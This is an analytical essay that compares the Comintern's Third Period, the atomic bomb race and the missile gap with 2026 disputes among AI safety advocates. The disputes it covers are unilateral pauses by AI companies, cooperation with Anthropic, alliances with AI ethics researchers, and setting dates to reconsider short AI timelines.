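The Comintern attacked left-wing socialists hardest because they kept discontented workers in socialist parties. Some people in AI safety make a similar argument about Anthropic, whose leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and which employs many safety researchers, but which also builds some of the most advanced systems. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses the company of saying in public what attracts effective altruists while telling officials much the same things as OpenAI's lobbyists do. If this is right, Anthropic's good reputation does harm by helping it recruit people who might otherwise oppose the AI race.

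In 2023 some supporters of an immediate halt had a similar complaint about moderates in their own field, who wanted companies to keep building larger systems under agreed safety rules. The supporters of a halt said this position helped Amodei portray their own as extreme.

This reasoning is similar enough to the doctrine of social fascism to ask whether urgency produces it, though it isn't a doctrine itself, since nobody can impose it on the rest of the field. The autumn 2026 dispute over whether companies should stop at once is a good test, because the people arguing largely agreed about the danger.

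### Should one company stop alone?

Scott Alexander started the dispute with an essay called *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", his name for the position he was attacking. Mowshowitz quotes his definition, which has three parts:

- Safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect their rivals to continue.
- Safety-minded employees should quit these companies, including those who work on safety.
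- Safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries race ahead.

Alexander would most like a global pause or, failing that, a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises this fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA*. These companies would race now to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They would work on making one system safe and release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up.

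Alexander objects that stopping now would ruin the fallback, because the safety-minded companies would lose their lead and the employees who care most about safety would be gone. He also doubts that stopping would make a global pause more likely.

An invented example shows what he and his opponents would have to disagree about. Suppose the chance of a global pause is *q*, the chance of a good outcome is *G* with a pause and *C* without one, and a campaign to stop unilaterally raises *q* by *d* but lowers *C* by *e*. The campaign breaks even when

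*d* = (1 − *q*)*e* ÷ (*G* − *C* + *e*)

The table assumes that *q* starts at 15% and that *G* is 85%.

| | Chance of a good outcome without a global pause | How much the campaign lowers it | Chance of a global pause needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, permanent stop | 50% | 10 points | 34% |
| Pessimist, permanent stop | 10% | 2 points | 17% |
| Optimist, conditional pause | 50% | 2 points | 20% |

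Someone optimistic about the fallback should support a permanent stop only if it would more than double the chance of a global pause. A pessimist needs an increase of about two percentage points, because the campaign risks so little. Much of the dispute is therefore about how hard it is to make AI safe under race conditions. Mowshowitz also lists this difficulty among the main assumptions behind the case for stopping, though he is unsure about it.

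The last row of the table shows the reply from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving prefers, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If no other company follows, it resumes training. The company would lose some time but keep its people and income, so the pause would harm the fallback much less.

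A company could instead promise to stop only if its rivals do. Alexander thinks this is easier to ask for, but Irving disagrees. The company would have to judge whether its rivals had really stopped from ambiguous evidence about their intentions, and Irving thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that pauses on its own can define the pause to suit its existing teams and start without waiting for a treaty.

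Irving complains that Alexander treated a conditional pause as a permanent one. Alexander has himself complained of a similar misunderstanding. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he imagines a supporter who proposes that America and China pause together, and an opponent who keeps replying that China will race ahead if America pauses alone.

Even a conditional pause gains very little time directly, so its value depends on influencing others. The AI Futures Project estimates that postponing a major training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic has doubted that the influence would be enough. Lawfare quotes the company's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

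*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* makes the opposite case. It proposes that Anthropic pause capabilities work for three months, let outsiders verify this, and ask its rivals to join. The main precedent is Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Mythos model, after which the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Altman and Hassabis have both said they would stop if others did. A commenter replied that a company can do this only once, and that it would very probably not lead to a global pause.

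OpenAI tried something smaller in August 2026, when it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause as a possible guide for the future. She thinks pacing should mean giving companies as much time as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. The pause shows that a leading company can stop part of its work and then resume, but it is a weak test of Irving's plan, which depends on a company inviting others to join and waiting to see whether they do.

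As with regulation, Katja Grace thinks stopping AI development too little would be far worse than stopping it too much. She also thinks a society that stopped would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, since people would not forget about something so valuable. She compares worrying about a permanent halt to being on fire and refusing help for fear of never getting warm again.

Grace's argument is strong for a pause that covers everyone. If AI could kill everyone, a delay of some years would do little harm by comparison, although it would be a real loss to people whose diseases AI might have cured in time. Her argument is weaker for a unilateral pause, because one company could stop far too much of its own work without slowing AI development worldwide nearly enough. Someone could accept Grace's view of the stakes and still agree with Alexander that a unilateral pause would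 put the wrong company ahead.

### Criticism without a break

Urgency does not always make AI safety groups reject people outside their own camp. The AI Futures Project wants AI research paused as soon as possible, while Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's second essay on pacing AI a step in the right direction and explained where he and his colleagues at the project disagreed.

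They fully support Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators. They also think governments should be able to block dangerous models, even though officials would have to make contested judgements.

They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. He seems to them to believe that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. They think reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. If China refused, they would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

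They also calculated what some of his measures would achieve, including a waiting period during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic will try as an experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

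These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the calculation for the longer period generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland and his colleagues would like a longer wait, but they value the 14-day experiment partly as practice. Someone who saw value only in a complete halt would have had little reason to calculate how many weeks a weaker measure gains.

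Mowshowitz (2026) treats Anthropic in much the same way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* praises the company for some costly decisions and finds others deeply disappointing. A leaked draft of the company's proposed AI law would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz thought it not clearly better than passing nothing. The next month Amodei wrote that states should be free to pass stricter laws. Nobody has shown that the criticism changed Amodei's mind, but he could at least use it, which would have been harder if his critics had simply told him to close the company.

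### People with the same deadline disagree

The table shows where six people in the dispute stand.

| Person | Timing | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Co-wrote *AI 2027* | Safety-minded staff should stay, while campaigners seek a global pause. |
| Lifland | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. | They should pause now, and many of Amodei's proposals deserve support. |
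| Mowshowitz | The chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is a little under 50%. | People should generally stop helping to build dangerous AI. |
| Amodei | AI that builds its own successors may come in the near future. | They should keep building, more slowly and under binding rules. |
| Decker | AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. | The leaders should keep their lead so that they can afford precautions. |
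| Buterin | Nobody should have more than medium confidence. | They should not race, even with good intentions. |

Lifland and Amodei both think AI could soon take over its own development, but Lifland wants to pause and Amodei wants to continue. Decker sees much less immediate danger than Alexander, yet both oppose a unilateral stop. So timelines do not determine who counts as an ally. Six people who write a lot in public are a small and unrepresentative sample, but they show that someone with short timelines can support or oppose a pause.

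A short deadline can even push people towards the AI companies. If AI will transform the world within two years, the companies now in the lead will probably build it, and anyone who wants to influence how they do so has to deal with them. Ord made the converse point that a long wait is a reason to compromise less. The Comintern in 1929 instead treated a short wait as a reason to compromise less.

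Urgency may still make the arguments harsher. A field with twenty years could try working inside companies and change course if that failed. If it has only two, people may feel that they have to choose now and that anyone who chooses differently is wasting the last chance. In the example above, a shorter deadline also makes a global pause less likely, which favours the fallback, and makes a good outcome without a pause less likely, which favours stopping. Two people who both become more worried may therefore disagree more.

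Buterin thinks the deeper change is that AI intellectuals around San Francisco have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, in which a few trusted people try to win on everyone's behalf. He finds Alexander's fallback functionally the same as the plan of someone who openly wants America to dominate. In both cases, people who consider themselves good rush to build powerful AI before others can. Any company or government could use the same reasoning, and a rival who can't see its intentions has strong reason to race too.

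Alexander replied that he prefers bargaining and had repeatedly said so (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). His question is what to do after someone has tried their hardest to strike a bargain and failed. That fairly answers the charge that he does not want cooperation, but Buterin's problem remains, since preparing to race may be one of the things that makes a bargain fail.

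The tone of this exchange is some evidence against a parallel with the Comintern. Pace finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful but still credits him with many virtues. He also says Alexander need not reply, since many people are writing against him and Pace doesn't want to win by numbers. Mowshowitz criticises the quality of Alexander's arguments at length, but accepts his strongest point, that people need a plan in case there is no global pause.

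### The case for treating a company as an opponent

Communists who called the SPD their main enemy misjudged its aims, since it did not want the dictatorship that later banned it. AI companies, by contrast, are deliberately building the technology that safety advocates fear. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, even the most careful company building it is a source of the danger, and advocates who oppose that company are not mistaken about who is responsible.

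Some advocates reach this conclusion without any forecast. They think it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, whatever competitors do, just as it is wrong to join a robbery even if somebody worse would otherwise take your place. Mowshowitz, who does not usually reason from fixed moral rules, still thinks anyone helping to build such a system needs "a damn good reason".

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) lists several arguments for the company's strategy before rejecting it. Commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If the risk from misaligned AI turned out to be negligible, Anthropic's strategy might even be the best one.

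But CA23 expects Anthropic to reach the critical point with a lead of less than a month. That would be a serious problem for Alexander's fallback, because the lead is supposed to provide time for the final safety work. With so short a lead, a three-month unilateral pause could also let a rival overtake. Decker fears this, and thinks companies that were no longer comfortably ahead would take more risks. A short lead therefore strengthens the case for an agreement that includes the rivals.

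A company's record on regulation is better evidence of whether it is an ally than its general reputation. Samin says Anthropic lobbied against mandatory safety policies and mostly did not support SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Anthropic eventually wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but said it was not certain. By late 2026 Amodei was asking for binding rules. An advocate can reasonably oppose the company on one bill and side with it on the next. Communists who had ruled out agreements with socialist leaders could not easily do this.

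### Moderates inside and near the companies

Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research defended a middle position in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). He contrasts moderates, who look for fairly cheap safety measures and try to persuade companies to adopt them, with radicals, who campaign for costly restrictions on AI development.

Shlegeris accepts the common criticism that moderates become too friendly to the companies, but his main point is that people's audiences affect their judgement. Moderates have to persuade company staff who know a great deal about AI and notice mistakes. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who have less knowledge and less time, so weak arguments are more likely to survive. He does not claim that this makes the radicals' policies wrong.

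Talking to company staff helps moderates with only some questions. Staff are good judges of whether a monitoring technique works, but they are less reliable on whether their employer should exist, since their salaries and friendships depend on it. A moderate who hears only from them may learn a lot about methods but be badly informed about strategy.

People deciding whether to take a job at an AI company face the same problem. Critics of this work argue that current safety techniques will not scale to superintelligence but make AI easier to sell. They add that these techniques reduce the chance of a warning shot, a limited disaster that might frighten people into stopping AI development. The warning-shot argument resembles the hope in 1932 that more Nazi terror would help the KPD grow. It assumes that the disaster would stay limited and that people would respond in the right way.

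Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, thinks refusing alignment jobs achieves nothing, because the company will hire someone equally skilled who cares less about extinction. He also thinks an employee who resigns attracts more attention than a person who never joined, and advises people to publish their red lines before they start. Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September supports the point about attention. It also suggests that staying and quitting are not always opposed strategies, since Coxon could warn people as an insider only because he had worked there.

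It is less clear whether insiders influence companies much in the meantime. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people working on safety or ethics had recently left by the time of its August pause. They may have had various reasons, but an employee who plans to use their influence later has to consider that they may lose it before then.

### Ethics groups and broad coalitions

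Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly work outside the companies, are another group of likely allies for AI safety. They study harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination, exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few firms. The two groups often criticise the same companies, but they have often criticised each other too.

The best-known clash between AI safety groups and their likely allies followed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of large language models, replied that the letter distracted people from present harms with hypothetical ones. They too wanted regulation, including rules requiring companies to disclose how they had built their systems and when people were looking at AI-generated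 material.

Timing is part of this disagreement. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within five years will see discrimination in hiring software as a smaller problem, and someone who thinks talk of superintelligence is hype will see the warnings as free advertising. But even if the forecasts had been later, the ethics researchers would still have objected to the philosophy behind much of the safety movement, which gives great weight to people who might live in the distant future.

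The charge that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms can be partly tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. The two concerns might still compete in parliaments, where politicians have limited time to write laws. But the results give safety groups little reason to regard ethics groups as rivals for public concern.

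An alliance for one specific purpose is less likely to drift in the way Leicht feared a broad movement might. In 2025 child-safety groups, state attorneys general and AI safety groups all opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, without needing to agree about superintelligence. Trotsky had urged German communists to form a similar kind of alliance.

The scope for such alliances depends on what the groups are demanding. Outside audits and public reports of serious incidents would help people who worry about discrimination as well as people who worry about extinction. A 90-day waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research would do little about discrimination. Rules that left advanced AI to a handful of approved companies could concentrate power further, so ethics groups would have good reason to oppose them even if they accepted every forecast of short timelines.

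## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it break down?

Unlike in the Comintern, nobody can expel an AI safety group from the field for doubting that AI will arrive soon. This is a large difference, but the two cases also have features in common.

| Feature | Comintern, 1928–34 | AI safety work based on short timelines | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring behaviour from a process | Economic crisis would drive workers to the communists. | Fast AI progress will push rivals to race or governments to act. | Yes |
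| Ranking work by the forecast | Strikes and new unions came before alliances. | Emergency work often comes before slow projects. | Yes |
| Cost of doubting | Doubters lost posts and party membership. | Doubters may lose standing or funding. | Partly |
| Authority | One executive gave binding orders. | Many groups choose for themselves. | Much less |
| Hope or fear | Members hoped for revolution. | Most people in the field fear catastrophe. | Yes, in a different form |
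| Acting too late | Communists might miss a chance to take power. | The damage might be permanent. | Less |
| Evidence | Leaders overruled figures with doctrine. | Tests measure what AI can do. | Less for AI's abilities, but still for people's reactions |

### What the two cases share

In both cases, people used a forecast about a process to predict how others would behave. Trotsky said the Comintern's programme described workers as becoming a little more revolutionary every day. He thought this repeated a mistake of the pre-war socialists, who had expected their vote to grow until it carried them into power. Trotsky (1930) complained in *Has France Entered the Period of Revolution?* that the Comintern had deduced "the greatest revolutionary events" from the course of strikes.

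Trotsky objected that political moods seldom move steadily in one direction and sometimes change abruptly. The same objection applies to people in AI safety who expected politicians to go on ignoring AI.

Both groups also set their priorities according to their forecasts, which is sensible in itself. It did so much harm in the Comintern because the forecast about workers was wrong and no member party was free to keep different priorities.

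The penalties for doubting are harder to compare. In AI safety, they are mostly lost reputation and money, and the doubters have not always been the ones at risk. Until the late 2010s, most academics ignored or ridiculed the idea that human-level AI might arrive within a lifetime, so the people who believed it risked their reputations.

### Command, fear and delay

The difference in authority weakens the parallel most. When the ECCI misjudged German workers, it imposed the same mistake on parties in Britain and France. An AI safety group that misjudges when advanced AI will arrive wastes mainly its own effort, and other groups can still follow different plans.

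But independent groups can end up making the same choice. A comment on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, explains how. Suppose all funders believe, correctly, that they should give priority to projects that help if AGI comes within ten years. If each pays for the few projects at the top of its list without checking what the others fund, a project that needs thirty years gets nothing. This problem is easier to fix than the Comintern's, since any funder who looks at the whole field can pay for what is missing.

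The parallel still holds, in a different form, when people fear what is coming instead of hoping for it. Communists wanted a revolution, so wishful thinking made it seem closer. People who fear AI would presumably like it to come later, and one of the people behind *AI 2027* wrote in the same discussion that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen.

But fear can also distort judgement. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton attributed his concern about extinction to being "mildly depressed". Hinton was talking about how bad the outcome might be, not when it would come, but a frightened person may also find early dates more convincing. So we cannot tell from motives alone which way a forecast is biased.

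Acting too late on AI might cause irreparable damage, whereas a party that misses one revolution can hope for another. This difference weakens the parallel, because the risk of a permanent loss can justify preparing for an early date even if one thinks it unlikely. But German communists suffered an irreparable defeat partly because they had hurried to fight the wrong opponent. The risk of being too late is therefore a good argument for urgent work that does little harm if the forecast is wrong, such as testing safeguards, but a much weaker argument for building dangerous systems faster.

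### Measurement and doctrine

Anyone can test whether an AI model solves a mathematical problem or finishes a programming task. This weakens the parallel, but the Comintern had measurements too. Trotsky listed early signs that a party could use to recognise a political upturn, including attendance at meetings, sales of communist literature, votes and new members.

The Comintern also had economic statistics. Varga (1929), in *Deux interventions de Varga au Xe plenum du CEIC et leur accueil*, a French record of the July plenum, compared wages with prices. In Britain, wages fell by less than 1% during 1928, while the cost of living fell by about 2.5% in the year to June 1929. In Germany, agreed wages rose by 5–8% and the cost of living by about 2%. Varga accepted that governments chose misleading contents for their price indexes, but argued that an index could still show the direction of change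 if its contents stayed the same.

Some of the replies were reasonable. Béla Kun, a Hungarian communist, pointed out that Varga had left out the unemployed. If real wages stay the same but employment falls by a fifth, workers as a whole can buy a fifth less. Remmele cited German insurance records that he said showed wages falling. A Dutch delegate, Seegers, noted that his country's price index ignored rents, which had risen sharply.

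Other delegates objected to the figures because of who used them or what they implied. Harry Pollitt said the British Conservatives had used the same numbers in their election campaign. Kolarov declared that bourgeois statistics had become fascist. Otto Kuusinen, who gave the main report, advised delegates to check what each figure proved, but warned that communists who handled bourgeois economics might catch vermin from it. He was willing to add Varga's evidence of farm and credit crises, which supported the forecast, to the resolution, but he rejected the wage figures, which did not support it.

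The Comintern's problem was more how its leaders treated data they disliked than a lack of data. AI forecasters could make the same mistake, especially when they go from what AI can do to how it will change society. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society depend more on people's views of history than on technical facts. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling. He extended the pattern to human thought and predicted that progress would become almost vertical by 2025. Another is the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who, like the Comintern, was more certain of the outcome than of how it would come about. In 1983 he thought superhuman machines were inevitable, although the process that would produce them "cannot yet be predicted".

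Since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, new results have settled some arguments about what AI can do. Their point now applies mainly to later steps, such as how quickly firms will reorganise around AI or whether governments will agree to slow it down. The parallel is nearly as strong as before for those questions, because there is no benchmark for how a government will react.

### How each side finds out that it is wrong

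Seven years passed between the Comintern's sixth and seventh congresses, and the sixth had been late too. Trotsky had asked in *The Third International After Lenin* why no congress had met for more than four years.

Under the Comintern's rules, parties that had held half the votes at the previous congress could demand a special congress. But a national party needed permission from the Comintern's Executive Committee to hold its own congress, and members could debate a question only until the leadership had decided it, so critics would have found it very hard to assemble a majority.

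Between congresses the ECCI judged its own forecasts, and in *On the Upgrade* (1929) the Comintern's journal repeated the July plenum's favourable verdict. According to *The Communist International*, the Comintern's leaders had changed almost entirely between 1922 and 1928. Few of those judging the forecasts can therefore have been in charge in 1921, when Trotsky admitted to the third congress that the founders had expected revolution too soon.

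The Comintern could still correct itself. Varga reminded the plenum of three occasions when comrades had called his views opportunist and the Comintern had later adopted them. In 1921 he argued that booms were possible within a long crisis of capitalism. At the fourth congress he wanted the programme to include demands short of revolution, and Bukharin had to withdraw the charge of opportunism within days. Later Varga predicted that British industry would reorganise on a large scale, which British communists had called impossible. But such correction depended on dissenters keeping their posts, and by 1929 the ECCI was removing them.

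AI forecasters have a better system for checking predictions than the Comintern had. They publish dated estimates, they have moved them both earlier and later, and outsiders can score them without anybody's permission. But forecasters often grade their own predictions, and companies keep some of the best evidence secret. People can also revise a date without reconsidering the plan they based on it.

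### A date for reconsidering

*Consider chilling out in 2028* tries to deal with this last problem. In June 2025 its author, who writes as Valentine, proposed a "collective stop loss order", named after an investor's order to sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level. Under the proposal, people focused on AI catastrophe should pause and seriously reconsider if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today". Valentine did not ask anyone to stop before then.

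One reason Valentine gives in *Consider chilling out in 2028* is that the community seemed to have spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. That makes sense when a danger is immediate, but when it unfolds slowly, it leaves everyone exhausted and still in danger. Valentine had also seen fear lead to burnout, deceit and contempt for outsiders. The danger always seemed to be growing, like a Shepard tone, a looped sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine suggests that early childhood trauma might explain why some people need the danger to seem so great, but admits that this is hard to test.

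The main objection was that 2028 was too early. One commenter thought most people with fairly short timelines expected AGI between about 2032 and 2037, so about 80% of recorded forecasts would not have failed by 2028. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030 if AI had not transformed the world by then.

A made-up example shows how much a 2027 without AGI should change someone's mind. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be right or to be overstating the chance of AGI by a factor of five.

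| Forecaster's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Chance if the forecaster is overstating it | Your trust in the forecaster before | Your trust if AGI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 3% | 50% | 47% |

The missed date counts noticeably against the aggressive forecaster but hardly at all against the cautious one, so a single date is a poor test for the whole field.

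Another commenter thought the timing was backwards, and that if burnout is a problem, most people should relax now and work hardest when the danger is close, while a few keep working at full speed in case it comes early. Someone else pointed out that a dangerous technology is just as worth preventing if it arrives late, which is a good reason to keep the goal but not to keep the same plan.

Valentine also foresaw that if *AI 2027* turned out wrong, its supporters could say that its publicity had changed the outcome, and carry on as before. Valentine asked what evidence would show whether this had happened or the forecast had simply been mistaken, but did not answer the question.

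By December 2026 the condition already looks unlikely to be met, since AI has solved famous mathematical problems and the head of a leading AI company has called for a slowdown. But "basically like it does today" is too vague to settle the argument. In 2028 Valentine could say that people were still saying AGI was just around the corner, and critics could reply that they had never expected it by then.

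Setting a date in advance is still a good idea, and the Comintern never did it. It would work better if each group named its own date, an event outsiders could check, and what it would change if the event had not happened by then. A group that expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could say now how much of its budget it would move to slower work in January 2028 if no such researcher existed.

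### What one case can show

The Comintern's history shows that intelligent, committed people can be roughly right about an approaching crisis and badly wrong about how others will respond to it, but one case cannot show how often this happens. Even in this case, Trotsky thought time was short but still wanted an alliance with the socialists.

The choice of case also introduces selection bias, because the Third Period is memorable for having ended in disaster. To learn whether urgency usually leads to bad decisions, one would also need cases of urgent people succeeding and of patient people failing.

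The Y2K computer problem may be a case in which urgent preparation worked. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, a United Nations centre tracked countries' preparations, and Russia and the United States cooperated to prevent false warnings of nuclear attack. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the warnings had been foolish, though nobody can say exactly how much damage the work prevented. Unlike with AI, the date was certain and programmers knew how to fix the fault.

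A history of missed dates is also weak evidence that an event will never happen. Developers of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum postponed a major technical change for years, then made it in September 2022. Anyone who expected another delay because of the earlier ones would have been wrong that time.

### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

In the Second World War and again in the 1950s, sincere American experts overstated how fast a rival was moving and helped start or speed up an arms race.

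In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In October 1941 Roosevelt approved an American programme, which took about 0.4% of national output in its peak year. In June 1942 Germany decided against a comparable effort. Its leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere.

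The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb project to deter, and resigned from the American one. He was the only scientist to do so. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

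Ellsberg joined the second race in 1958, when he began working at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. At the time, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 Ellsberg learned that a new estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of producing missiles like sausages. By then the United States was already rapidly building more missiles.

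The atmosphere at RAND resembled that in parts of today's AI safety field. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks, believing he was helping to save the world. Neither he nor another young colleague joined the generous pension plan, because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Valentine reports hearing people worried about AI say much the same about saving for retirement.

In several ways these are closer precedents than the Comintern. The experts feared a disaster instead of hoping for a revolution, and the technology's progress could in principle be checked. But they misjudged a rival's progress. The physicists were right that a bomb was possible within a few years, since the United States built one less than four years after Roosevelt approved the effort. Their experience therefore gives no reason to doubt short AI timelines.

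The comparison is a much better warning to people who conclude from short timelines that they have to race. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in AI's power to transform society creates pressure to develop it first. A government that starts a crash programme because it wrongly thinks a rival has one may cause the rival to start one. The same danger applies to Alexander's fallback plan, in which safety-minded companies race now to widen their lead.

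The precedents have limits. AI companies release competing models every few months, so the race between them is real. A foreign government's secret programme is much harder to detect. Governments can also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It was also not clearly unreasonable to start the American project, since German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom and Germany did not give up the race until 1942. Continuing the project without finding out whether Germany was still competing is easier to criticise.

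Nobody knows how much later the bomb would have come without that fear. The United States would have found it harder to justify the cost in peacetime, but the basic physics was public, and another country might have built one eventually.

The atomic bomb and the missile gap are closer precedents than the Comintern for deciding whether to race, but the Comintern is more useful for deciding whom to work with or how to treat people who doubt the forecast. Secrecy prolonged both American mistakes because few people could see the evidence or challenge it. A government that fears a rival's AI programme can look for signs that are hard to hide, such as new data centres or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing.
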